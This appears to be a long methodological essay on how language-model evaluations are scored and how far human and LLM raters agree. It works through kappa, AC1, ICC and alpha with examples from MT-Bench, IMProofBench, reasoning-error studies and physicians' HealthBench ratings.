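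These figures are illustrations, because real failures are rarely independent. With five turns and a 90% success rate per turn, the share of conversations that pass could be anywhere from 50%, if no conversation contains more than one failure, to 90%, if the failures all fall in the same conversations. A model that misunderstands the request at the start may fail turn after turn, which would bring the share closer to 90%.

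The rule also magnifies raters' mistakes. Suppose all five replies are good, but each rater wrongly fails 5% of good replies at random. Each rater will then fail 23% of the conversations. Two raters will disagree on 9.5% of the replies but 35% of the conversations. These errors can't cancel out, because passing the other replies doesn't make up for wrongly failing one.

### Scoring a conversation by its worst reply

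*MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar rule on a finer scale. It has 1,388 dialogues of about three turns each. GPT-4 scores every reply from 1 to 10, and the lowest score becomes the score for the dialogue.

Bai and colleagues argue that one failed reply can spoil a closely connected conversation. They also give a reason specific to their test, in which the model sees prepared earlier replies instead of its own. A model can pick up the pattern from these and do better in later turns, which would inflate an average. On two tasks, a small model's scores rose from turn to turn when it was given the prepared replies, but gradually fell when it had to continue from its own.

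To check the rule, five experts rated 100 complete dialogues. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with theirs 87% of the time when a dialogue's score was its lowest turn score, but only 75% when it was the average. The experts seem to have judged a dialogue more by its worst reply than by its typical one, although they had no formula to follow. If other raters do the same, their overall scores will tend to fall as conversations get longer. However, each dialogue in this test targets one ability, such as remembering an earlier detail, so a single failure often defeats the dialogue's purpose. Raters may be more forgiving of casual chat.

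Random rating errors also lower the result when the lowest score is used. Suppose five replies all deserve an 8, and the rating errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected average is still 8, but the expected lowest score is about 7.42, which is 0.58 too low. The shortfall is 0.28 with two turns and 0.77 with ten, because a longer conversation has more chances for an unusually low score.

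Errors of this size can't explain the largest gaps in the test. The 21 models averaged 8.44 for changing the format of a text and 3.61 for mathematical reasoning. A gap of almost five points must come mainly from worse replies or stricter scoring instructions.

### Rules that raise scores with length

Other rules have the opposite effect. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on requests that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose. For example, a simulated user asks how to impersonate a celebrity on Instagram, then explains that the question is for a marketing course. Each item on a checklist of the information this user needs counts as covered if any reply covers it. The worst reply sets the harm score.

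When the user explained the purpose, each reply from the second turn onwards covered about 32% of the checklist, and by the sixth turn the replies together had covered 66.4%. The average harm score per reply rose from 1.72 to 2.56 on a scale of 1 to 5, but the score for the worst reply in a conversation averaged 3.2 across the models. Combined coverage and the worst-reply score cannot fall as turns are added, so longer conversations tend to look both more helpful and more harmful.

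Both rules suit what they measure, because users can keep useful information from any turn, but a later reply may not undo the damage from an earlier harmful one.

An all-or-nothing rule is right when one failure ruins the result. The dinner plan fails if the dessert could make a guest seriously ill, and a proof fails if it depends on a false step. The rule is too harsh when a user asks five unrelated trivia questions, because one wrong answer leaves the other four just as useful. It is also too harsh when the model corrects a mistake before the user has acted on it.

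Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by reporting success per turn as well as per conversation. The tool-use test gave both figures, so readers could see how much of the best agent's low score came from requiring three successes in a row. A second rater should also confirm any failure that causes a whole conversation to be scored as a failure.

### Why kappa falls when nearly every answer passes

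If two raters both pass nearly every answer, they will often agree by chance, so kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. The table compares two pairs of raters, with each pair agreeing on 84 of 100 answers.

| | Each passes 50 | Each passes 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 42 | 82 |
| Both fail | 42 | 2 |
| They disagree | 16 | 16 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.11 |

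Researchers call this the kappa paradox, but the low value reflects real disagreement. In the second pair, the raters agree that most answers are good but barely agree on which ones are bad. Each rater fails ten answers, and only two of these are the same, where chance alone would give one.

High raw agreement can be worse than chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of two raters who each use the same label 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly below chance.

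Kappa can therefore fall as models improve, even if raters stay equally accurate. Suppose two raters each judge 95% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 90.5% of answers regardless of what share are good, but kappa will change with that share.

| Share of answers that are good | 50% | 70% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

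### When lopsided verdicts are not the whole reason

Zheng, Morgan and colleagues also had 38 people rate whether their simulated users' messages sounded natural, with three people reading each conversation. A majority of the three called 82.1% of the 421 messages natural, but kappa was only 0.057 and alpha 0.069.

Lopsided verdicts explain less of this than they seem to, because the individual votes split 73% to 27%, which isn't extreme. If each rater called any message natural with probability 0.73, whatever it said, a majority of three would call 82.1% of messages natural (0.73³ + 3 × 0.73² × 0.27), and all three would call 2.0% unnatural. In fact, all three called 2.6% unnatural. The votes therefore look much as they would if raters had not distinguished between the messages at all.

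Part of the problem was how lenient raters were, with individual raters calling between 11.9% and 100% of the messages natural. A rater who calls every message natural doesn't help identify the unnatural ones, and the strictest rater may have misunderstood the scale. The messages may also have been too similar to tell apart, because one language model wrote all the users' follow-ups.

Only 14.2% of the disagreements involved the extreme labels "completely natural" and "not at all natural", so Zheng, Morgan and colleagues argue that raters differed mainly over degree. This suggests few raters held opposite views, but it does not show that raters could pick out the same unnatural messages.

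The effect of leniency is easier to isolate in *ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026), which presents a method for building tests of proverb understanding. Three LLM judges scored the naturalness of short Arabic stories from 1 to 5. Each story got at least a 4 from two or more judges, yet alpha was −0.24, which means agreement was worse than chance. The judges' average scores were 4.00, 4.52 and 4.98.

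When Haj Ahmed and Grissom adjusted the scores so that each judge had the same average and spread, alpha rose to 0.09. Differences in how the judges used the scale therefore explain why alpha was negative, but not why it stayed close to zero. Haj Ahmed and Grissom conclude that the judges did not genuinely disagree about which items were good. But the judges also didn't agree much about which stories were better than others. The most lenient judge gave nearly all the stories full marks, which left few differences between them to compare.

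### A high figure and a low one from the same votes

Haldar and Hockenmaier recalculated agreement among the human voters in MT-Bench, using 761 comparisons with at least two votes each. They report an accuracy of 0.827 but an alpha of 0.478, and conclude that accuracy exaggerates agreement because it does not correct for agreement by chance.

Chance explains only part of the difference. The accuracy figure compares each vote with the majority vote, which that vote helped decide. If three people vote A, A and B, two of the three match the majority, but only one of the three possible pairs agrees. The alpha also treats a tie as the midpoint between the two models, so a tie vote only partly disagrees with a vote for either model.

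The original MT-Bench figures are a better check. Corrected for chance, the labellers' raw agreement is about 0.45 on first turns and 0.51 on second turns. The recalculated alpha falls between these values, so its low level does not show that the labellers agreed less than previously reported.

The choice of statistic did not change the ranking of the LLM judges either. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared four judges with the human votes. Qwen 3 ranked first and Llama 3.1 last by both accuracy and alpha.

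### Gwet's AC1 and its critics

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) proposed AC1, a chance-corrected agreement statistic that differs from kappa only in how it estimates chance agreement.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, that estimate is 2p(1 − p), where p is the raters' average pass rate. It is 50% when half the answers pass and 18% when 90% pass. The reasoning is that raters guess only on hard cases, and a very lopsided set of verdicts probably contains few of them. Kappa is based on the opposite assumption, so its estimate of chance agreement rises from 50% to 82% over the same change in pass rate.

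The two can differ widely. *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies* (2023) calculated both for the same ratings of medical research. Kappa was usually much lower, and the gap was largest where the verdicts were most uneven.

AC1 avoids the paradox but can make careless rating look reliable. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's estimate of chance agreement cannot exceed 50%, even if some raters classify entirely at random. The table adds a pair of raters who each pass 90% of answers without reading them. It also includes the G index, which always sets chance agreement at 50% for two categories.

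| | Each passes 50, agree on 84 | Each passes 90, agree on 84 | Each passes 90 at random, agree on 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| G index | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| AC1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

AC1 has a serious weakness if it can reach 0.78 for people who haven't read the answers. But kappa reveals little about the second pair either, because their votes barely differ from random ones. To find out whether raters can recognise bad answers, researchers need to show them more bad answers.

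Statisticians have not settled on a replacement. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), which compared many such measures, rates the G index above kappa and finds that AC1 gives fair estimates when verdicts are uneven. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, report that experts still disagree about how to estimate chance agreement, including whether it should depend on the number of categories, the skew of the verdicts or the difficulty of the task.

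Researchers who switch to AC1 also lose the usual points of comparison. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) warns against comparing AC1 with kappa, or describing it with the labels used for ranges of kappa, such as "substantial" agreement.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four annotators checked 60 items from a test about images. AC1 was 0.88 on whether the question was sound and 0.85 on whether the reference answer was correct. But nearly all the majority verdicts were "yes", and two people who said "yes" 95% of the time without looking at the items would get an AC1 of about 0.90.

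Agreement on the coherence of the explanations was 0.50, measured with a weighted version of AC1. Cai and colleagues deliberately included incoherent explanations, so the coherence scores varied much more than the answers about soundness. That difference alone could lower the statistic, so the 0.50 is not enough to conclude that coherence is more subjective than soundness.

### The choice of scale

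In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six language models score material from six tests on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The models could use fractions, so 3.5 out of 5 should correspond to 7 out of 10. On moral dilemmas, their scores matched closely across the three scales, with an average intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.958. On MT-Bench answers, the average ICC was only 0.740, and the smallest model's was 0.479. Converting scores from one scale to another is therefore unreliable for open-ended answers.

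Twelve graduate students also scored 150 of the items on all three scales. Overall, their average scores agreed most with the models' scores on the 0-to-5 scale (ICC 0.853) and least on the 0-to-10 scale (0.805). On MT-Bench, agreement was highest on the 0-to-10 scale, but this may be chance because only 25 items came from each test.

The same study shows that agreement can look poor even when scores are close. On the 0-to-5 scale, the average gap between human and model scores was 0.43 points for MT-Bench answers and 0.51 for judgements of how similar two sentences are. Yet the ICC was 0.517 for MT-Bench and 0.905 for sentence similarity.

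This can happen because the ICC, like kappa, tends to be lower when the items are more alike. Suppose rating errors have a variance of 0.2. If the true scores have a variance of 2, the ICC is 2 / 2.2 = 0.91. If the answers are so similar in quality that their true scores have a variance of only 0.2, the ICC falls to 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.50, although the raters are just as precise.

A maximum score also lowers the average, and lowers it more when raters make larger errors. Suppose every answer deserves a 5 out of 5, and raters record any higher impression as a 5. If their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25, the average score will be 4.90. With a standard deviation of 1, it will be 4.60. If raters are less certain about conversations than about facts, faultless conversations will score lower than faultless factual answers.

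### Comparisons that don't hold across categories

If every turn has to pass, a pass rate for ten-turn conversations is not comparable with one for single questions. An average score is also not comparable with a lowest-turn score, or a score out of 5 with a halved score out of 10. Comparing two models is safer if both are tested on the same conversations under the same scoring rule, although a ceiling effect can still hide the difference between them.

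Agreement figures are only comparable if they describe the same number of raters. The twelve students' average scores on MT-Bench had an ICC of 0.899, but by the standard conversion, the figure for a single student is about 0.43. Comparing 0.899 with another study's result for individual raters would make the students seem far more consistent than they were.

Small differences in kappa between categories call for similar caution. In the tutoring study, kappa was about 0.04 lower for conversations than for single questions. For the two raters who are each right 95% of the time, raising the share of good items from 70% to 80% would lower kappa by 0.05. A difference in pass rates could therefore explain the whole gap, even if the conversations were no harder to judge.

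Raw agreement also depends on pass rates. The IMProofBench graders agreed far more often on final results than on mathematical insight. If each grader passed nearly all the final results, or failed nearly all of them, but passed about half the answers on insight, chance would account for much of the gap. Researchers can settle this by publishing, for each criterion, how many answers both graders passed, how many both failed and how many they disagreed on.

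## Does disagreement follow the task or the criterion? Evidence from graded reasoning

If reasoning were subjective as a category, graders would disagree about it on every criterion. If only some criteria are subjective, agreement should vary by criterion even when the reasoning stays the same. Votes sorted by subject, as in the German MT-Bench, can't distinguish between these explanations, because each subject has its own questions and answers. A better test is to have the same people judge the same reasoning by several criteria.

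### Eight questions about the same proofs

*IMProofBench* comes closest to that test. Research mathematicians wrote its problems, and each normally grades the models' solutions to their own problems without knowing which model wrote each solution. Eighteen of the problems had several graders, which gave 144 pairs of grades covering the overall grade and all eight yes-or-no categories.

| Category | What the grader decides | Pairs that agreed |
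|---|---|---|
| Correct end result | Is the final answer right? | 93.7% |
| Problem understanding | Does the solution identify what there is to prove or calculate? | 81.5% |
| Useful progress | Would it help someone learning the topic? | 75.9% |
| Hallucinated facts | Does it cite theorems, papers or results that don't exist? | 74.4% |
| Conceptual error | Does it misunderstand a concept at a basic level? | 74.0% |
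| Calculation error | Does it contain a slip in arithmetic or algebra? | 70.4% |
| Mathematical insight | Is the approach creative or new? | 68.9% |
| Incorrect logic | Does it contain an invalid step? | 66.7% |

The percentages exclude pairs in which either grader chose "not sure" or "not applicable", which may make agreement on the harder questions look better than it was.

The research team contrasts objective categories, such as the end result, with subjective ones, such as insight and logic. The top row fits this distinction, but several of the low rows concern facts, such as whether a theorem exists or a line of algebra is right. Graders agreed about calculation errors hardly more often than about insight. Agreement may depend as much on how much the grader has to search as on how much the grader has to judge. To grade the end result, a grader compares one line with a known answer.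 To declare a proof free of calculation errors, the grader has to check every line, and missing a single error is enough to cause a disagreement with a colleague.

The end result's lead is too large to be due to chance. The six lowest rows are too close to rank, because a figure near 70% from 144 pairs has a margin of error of about 8 points, or more if pairs from the same problem tend to have the same outcome.

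These are also raw percentages, and correcting them for chance could change the order. In the benchmark's main results, calculation errors occur in fewer than 20% of each model's solutions. If graders flagged them in 20% of the double-graded solutions, chance alone would give 68% agreement, and the observed 70.4% would correspond to a kappa of only 0.08. If graders saw insight in half the solutions, 68.9% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.38. Graders may therefore have agreed more on insight than on calculation errors, even though insight sounds more subjective. Agreement would probably still be highest on the end result, since its kappa would be about 0.80 even if 80% of the results were right.

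On the overall progress grade, from 0 to 3, pairs of graders gave the same grade 56.2% of the time and came within one point of each other 89.6% of the time. Kappa was 0.40. Together, the exact-match rate and kappa imply that graders would have matched about 27% of the time by chance, close to the 25% expected if they used all four grades equally often. Uneven use of the grades therefore can't explain the low kappa. It reflects real disagreement, though three-quarters of the disagreements were by a single point.

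One benchmark problem suggests how such a difference can arise. The task was to find a closed formula for the number of graphs of a certain kind. GPT-5 found one and received full marks. Grok 4 received 2 out of 3 for a very short sketch whose formula still contained a long sum. A mathematician who cared mainly about the count might have given the sketch a 3, and one who wanted to see the argument might have given it a 1.

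When the team looked into the discrepancies, they found instead that the second grader sometimes marked a solution as incorrect because they didn't know that a result the model cited exists and applies. The problem's author is less likely to make this mistake, so the official grades are probably more reliable than the 144 pairs suggest. The models' style makes it easier both to reject a real result and to accept a false one. A grader who doesn't know the literature can't tell the two apart, and the models' wrong proofs often contain a single false claim, stated with confidence, such as a "well-known result" that supposedly supplies the key step.

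### Changing the question about a reasoning trace

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) studied whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. They planted a flawed argument at the start of the model's reasoning, then checked which answer the rest of the text supported and whether it pointed out the flaw. An LLM judge did most of the checking. To test it, eight graduate students labelled parts of the responses, with two students on each. The students' agreement (kappa) was 0.921 on which answer a passage supported and 0.700 on whether it explicitly identified the planted flaw.

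The form showed the students the planted argument and the correct answer, so they did not have to find the flaw themselves, only decide what counted as identifying it. If a model writes "let me recompute that" and arrives at a different number, one student might count this as identifying the flaw, while another might want the model to name the wrong step.

However, much of the gap between the two kappas probably comes from how kappa corrects for chance agreement. The LLM judge matched the students' labels 95.2% of the time on the supported answer and 93.8% on the flaw, yet its kappas with the students were 0.921 and 0.703. Models rarely pointed out the flaw, so two people would agree on that question about 79% of the time by chance, compared with about 39% for the supported answer. Graduate students also reviewed a sample of the planted arguments, judging whether each was coherent and subtle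 enough to mislead a non-expert. Pairs of students agreed on 85.5% of these, which is a clearer sign that judgement lowers agreement, although the items were different.

A smaller study varied only how annotators reached a label. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) had two annotators read 34 reasoning traces from each of two related models, one of them trained to reason at length. The annotators classified each trace's style as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. They also noted whether the trace explicitly used logical language, appealed to everyday interpretation, or expressed uncertainty.

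| Model | Kappa for one overall label | Kappa for a label built from the three notes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to reason at length | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Not trained to do so | 0.15 | 0.19 |

With the first model, annotators often saw the same signals but combined them differently, so that usually one chose "formal" and the other "mixed". A fixed rule for combining the signals removed some of that disagreement, but it barely helped with the second model, whose traces gave fewer explicit signals. The annotators were judging style rather than quality, but a grader who has to combine a proof's strengths and faults into a grade from 0 to 3 faces the same problem.

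### How agreement on errors varies between studies

Other studies that asked graders to find errors got very different results. The studies used different material, graders and statistics, so their figures show how wide the range is but can't be ranked precisely.

In *GRACE*, Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023) gave two annotators 100 model solutions to school maths problems, each with a reference solution. The annotators had to mark the first step with a major mistake, if there was one, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.93. One of them then labelled 400 solutions and found major mistakes in 5% to 9%. If mistakes were as rare in the first 100, a kappa of 0.93 means the two annotators disagreed about roughly one solution. Two more disagreements would have lowered kappa to about 0.78.

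Annotators also agreed well on legal argument, which seems more open to interpretation than school maths. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) used questions about US civil procedure, the rules for bringing lawsuits. One question is where a student is legally domiciled if she is taking a two-year course in Denver and her plans for afterwards are unclear. Many models chose Montana because the course is temporary, but the expert answer is Denver. Three annotators checked each step of ten answers for misinterpretations, irrelevant premises and invented facts, and their average kappa was 0.819. They had eleven written guidelines and the expert's answer, which probably explains much of the agreement. The sample was also very small, with only ten answers from one small model.

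In *The Open Proof Corpus*, judges decided only whether a whole proof was correct. The 13 judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. Two of them graded each of about 500 proofs, and they agreed on 90.4%. The paper lists this figure as human accuracy, but it measures agreement between judges. If judges make mistakes independently, this level of agreement implies that each is wrong about 5% of the time. The true rate could be higher, because two judges who overlook the same error will agree.

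About 43% of all proofs in the corpus are correct. If the same share of the double-graded proofs were correct, chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa about 0.80. The procedure probably raised agreement, because judges could decline to grade a proof they found too convoluted and, for most of the project, saw a list of possible errors generated by a language model.

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) reports much lower agreement in REVEAL, a collection of 1,002 step-by-step answers to questions such as whether California or Texas has more people. Five annotators judged each step. They compared factual steps with passages from Wikipedia and decided whether inferences followed from the earlier steps. Alpha was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences.

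These two values come from the same set of answers and are nearly equal. Annotators found it about as hard to agree on whether a passage supports a claim as on whether a conclusion follows, though the factual question offered more labels. The alpha of 0.46 may understate the annotators' consistency. About 87.5% of the inferences were correct, and if individual verdicts were split in the same proportion, an alpha of 0.46 would correspond to raw agreement of about 88%, close to the figure for whole proofs.

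| Study | What graders decided | What they could compare with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | Where is the first major mistake? | Reference solution | Kappa 0.93 |
| Mishra and colleagues | What errors does each step contain? | Expert's answer | Kappa 0.82 |
| *The Open Proof Corpus* | Is the whole proof correct? | Official solution, if available | 90.4% raw, kappa about 0.80 |
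| Jacovi and colleagues | Does a passage support this fact? | Wikipedia passages | Alpha 0.49 |
| Jacovi and colleagues | Does this step follow from earlier ones? | The earlier steps | Alpha 0.46 |
| *IMProofBench* | How much progress did the solution make? | Author's solution | Kappa 0.40 |

Graders tended to agree more when they had a trusted solution and a narrow question. The last row shows that a solution alone is not enough for agreement. A research problem may have a valid proof that is very different from the author's, and some of the benchmark's graders saw approaches that were new to them.

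The criterion affects scores as well as agreement. On competition problems with numerical answers, *The Open Proof Corpus* compared how often models found the right answer with how often they also gave a valid proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 found the right answer about equally often. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. The judges saw anonymous proofs and followed the same rules for both models, so o3's larger drop was probably due to worse proofs rather than strict grading.

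### Why a step is harder to judge than an answer

Graders have to decide how much a written proof may skip, so *The Open Proof Corpus* defines which omissions and how many small mistakes a correct proof may contain. The researchers worked out these rules with the judges and revised them after a pilot with about 300 proofs. Most of the remaining disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked, which rewording the rules could not prevent.

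Graders also have to decide whether an error is serious. Khalifa and colleagues count a mistake as major if the step contains incorrect information, or if the solver would have to undo the step to reach the correct solution. By this definition, using k for both numbers in the proof about odd numbers is a major mistake, because the writer has to go back and change one of the letters. The definition doesn't specify how many marks to deduct for the mistake.

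An early error carries over into later steps. One of the school maths problems says that Aaron has 5 more jewels than half of Raymond's 40, and that Siobhan has 2 fewer than Aaron. A faulty solution doesn't halve Raymond's jewels, so it gives Aaron 40 + 5 = 45 instead of 25. The next step subtracts 2 correctly, but gives Siobhan 43 instead of 23 because it starts from the wrong number.

Researchers treat that second step differently. The annotators who looked for the first major mistake would mark only the first step. Other annotations in the same study recorded whether the solution so far could still lead to the right answer, and by that test both steps fail. Jacovi and colleagues leave the correctness of an inference undefined if it follows an incorrect one. A grader with no rule might pass the subtraction. Four careful people could therefore agree on everything that happened in the solution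 and still label its second step differently.

Jacovi and colleagues examined 52 inferences on which no label received three of the five votes. They traced the disagreement to an invalid earlier step in 29% of these inferences, problems with calculations or units in 42%, and unclear references or standards in 31%. An inference could have more than one problem. They think better instructions and annotators with more knowledge of the subject would reduce some of this disagreement, even though they had already revised the task over three pilot rounds.

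Classifying an error can be harder than noticing it. A false statement in a legal argument may be an invented fact, a misreading of the rule, or a misreading that led to an invented fact. Mishra and colleagues needed long discussions to separate these types, and let annotators give a step more than one label. When they asked GPT-4o for the exact type of error, it often disagreed with the human annotators. If researchers only need to know whether an argument works, asking graders to classify its errors adds disagreement for no benefit.

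### What machine-checked proofs settle

Formal verification answers one of these questions without human graders. The writer states the theorem and proof in a language such as Lean or Isabelle, and a program checks that every step follows from the stated assumptions. The program always gives the same verdict on the same proof, so agreement is perfect. In Lean, the proof about odd numbers would fail if it used k for both, because the general theorem allows the two numbers to differ, and the writer could not rely on a sympathetic reader to fill the gap.

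But someone might state the theorem itself with a single k. The proof would then pass while establishing only a weaker claim, so people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

The program also can't assess whether a valid proof is insightful, clear or useful to a student. It accepts a proof that checks a thousand cases one by one as readily as a two-line argument. Mathematicians who trust the program can still disagree about which proof is better.

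A model can also score low on formal proofs because it struggles with the formal language, even if its mathematics is strong. In 2025, *The Open Proof Corpus* compared models on 114 problems from the Putnam, a difficult undergraduate competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in ordinary prose, solved almost 83% of them according to human judges, while the best formal prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved under 19%. Another formal system, Seed-Prover, had already reached 50% on the wider collection with a more elaborate method. These figures are no guide to how current systems perform.

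Outside mathematics, people first have to choose a standard of validity. Ozeki and colleagues give the example of inferring from "2 + 2 is not 5" that "if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside." This inference is valid in classical logic, where any "if" statement with a false condition is true. In everyday reasoning, people generally reject it because the car has nothing to do with the sum. Conversely, someone who hears "you may have cake or fruit" will conclude that cake is allowed, but the standard logic of permission does not support that conclusion.

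Four models trained to reason at length gave the everyday verdict on 1.3% of problems like the one about the car. A rater who applied the everyday standard would fail them on almost every problem, while one who applied classical logic would pass them on most. Neither rater would be making a mistake, and a proof checker could not show which standard to apply.

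## Does disagreement come from missing information or from real ambiguity? Evidence from physicians' ratings

Two physicians may disagree about a model's medical advice because the patient left out a detail, or because medicine has no settled answer to the question. Researchers can reduce the first kind of disagreement by supplying the missing details, but the second kind will persist even among well-informed experts. Researchers can compare the two causes using physicians' ratings from HealthBench, a test of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025.

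### How physicians marked the replies

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health professional. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test. A language model generated most of the conversations (*Medmarks*, 2026). Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, had a language model classify the conversations and found that 40.6% of the 3,692 involving ordinary users had more than one turn.

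Physicians wrote a median of 11 criteria per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, a reply earns 7 points under one criterion if it "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and loses 8 under another if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, *Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026).

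An LLM judge normally grades the replies. To check the judge, OpenAI had physicians grade replies against 34 general criteria that several physicians had agreed were important, such as sending emergency cases to hospital. The physicians judged only whether a reply met a criterion and never scored a conversation as a whole.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

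### What the variance shares measure

Borgohain and Mariathas attributed 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts to the physician, 15.8% to the criterion and 81.8% to everything else.

Differences in physicians' leniency account for a small share of the variation in ratings, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in how often physicians mark a criterion as met. Seven physicians had unusual marking patterns, but leaving out their verdicts lowered the overall rate of disagreement by only 0.06 points.

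The criterion's share of the variance in verdicts reflects how much harder some criteria are to meet than others. It does not measure disagreement, because two physicians can agree that most replies fail a hard criterion. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed whether physicians disagreed on a case, instead of which verdict they gave, the criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance.

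The paper attributes the remaining 81.8% of the variance to rater-by-answer disagreement and within-rater inconsistency. This overstates them, because the statistical model has no term for the case, so the remainder also includes real differences between replies. For example, if every pair of physicians agreed on every case and half the replies met each criterion, the physician and criterion shares would both be zero and the remainder would be 100%.

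The published rates allow a rough correction that is not in the study. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the probability that two physicians disagree about it. If every case had two raters, the average within-case variance would be 0.225 / 2 ≈ 0.11, or roughly 60% of the total variance of about 0.18.

| Source of variance | Published share | Approximate share with cases separated |
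|---|---|---|
| Physician leniency | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Other differences between cases | Part of the 81.8% | 22% |
| Disagreement over particular cases, including inconsistency | Part of the 81.8% | 60% |

About a quarter of the remainder is therefore probably not disagreement. Disagreement over particular cases is still by far the largest share, and leniency is the smallest.

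The same rates give an approximate alpha. If physicians assigned verdicts at random but still marked 77% of criteria as met, two of them would disagree 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of the time. The observed disagreement rate was 22.5%, so alpha is 1 − 0.225 / 0.354, or about 0.36. For comparison, ten physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reached an alpha of 0.598 on whether answers were correct but only 0.208 on how difficult the questions were.

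The missing case term also weakens another of Borgohain and Mariathas's results. When they added HealthBench's labels for conversation theme and criterion type to their model, the remainder barely changed. But both physicians on a case see the same conversation and criterion, so these labels could only have explained some of the differences between cases, not why one physician marks the criterion as met and the other doesn't.

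### Missing details and medical ambiguity

For 711 of the conversations, physicians had separately agreed on what kind of uncertainty was present. Uncertainty is reducible if the user could remove it by adding a missing detail or rewording an unclear question. For example, someone who asks what to take for a headache may not have mentioned that they are pregnant. Irreducible uncertainty would remain however much the user explained. *ClinAlign* (2026), a paper on training medical models on clinicians' preferences, uses "irreducible" for cases that need an examination or a test.

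Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often physicians split on replies to these conversations.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed about twice as often when information was missing or unclear. Medical ambiguity alone made almost no difference to the odds of disagreement, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% lower to 25% higher than with no uncertainty.

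A separate set of labels, covering 3,230 cases, records whether the conversation contained enough context. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases without enough context and 25.8% of cases with enough, so missing context can't be the only cause of disagreement.

The type of uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas take this as a sign that most disagreement would remain even if the conversations were better written. They are probably right, but 3.4% makes the effect look smaller than it is. Whether physicians disagree on a particular case is largely unpredictable, so even a factor that doubles the rate of disagreement explains little of the variation.

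If physicians had split on only 13.2% of the cases with reducible uncertainty, the total number of splits across all three groups would have been 31% lower. Supplying the missing information could therefore prevent up to about a third of the disagreements in this sample, if missing information caused the higher rate of splits in those cases.

Missing information may not be the whole cause, because Borgohain and Mariathas do not report adjusting this comparison for the criterion being judged. A physician marking a reply to a vague question may have to decide whether the model asked for enough detail, while one marking a reply to a clear question may only have to check a fact. Physicians disagreed more often on HealthBench's conversations about seeking context (30.0%) than on those about hedging (19.2%), which test whether the model expresses the right amount of uncertainty. The three groups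 in the table also have a combined rate of 19.2%, so the uncertainty labels may cover only the hedging conversations, about a fifth of HealthBench.

Vague questions may also lead models to write middling replies. If a model should have asked whether the user was pregnant and which other medicines they were taking, but asked only about the medicines, one physician might give it credit and another might not. Both would know what was missing but disagree about how to score a partly successful reply, as in the third explanation.

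### Why an uncertain diagnosis need not divide physicians

Physicians can be unsure about a patient and still agree about a reply. Suppose a user describes a lump and asks whether it is cancer. No physician can tell from the description, but they may all agree that the reply should recommend an examination. The near-identical rates of 13.2% and 13.4% therefore don't mean that physicians agree about ambiguous medical questions.

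Physicians disagree more when they have to decide what the patient should do. In *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), emergency physicians judged how urgently people needed care in cases that included HealthBench conversations and patients' Reddit posts. Five physicians read each of 667 cases and chose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately. They could also choose two neighbouring levels if both were reasonable.

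Even with that option, the physicians disagreed so much on 217 cases (33%) that Linzmayer and colleagues classed them as ambiguous. Alpha was 0.041 for these cases and 0.863 for the rest, but most of that gap is a result of sorting the cases by how much physicians disagreed.

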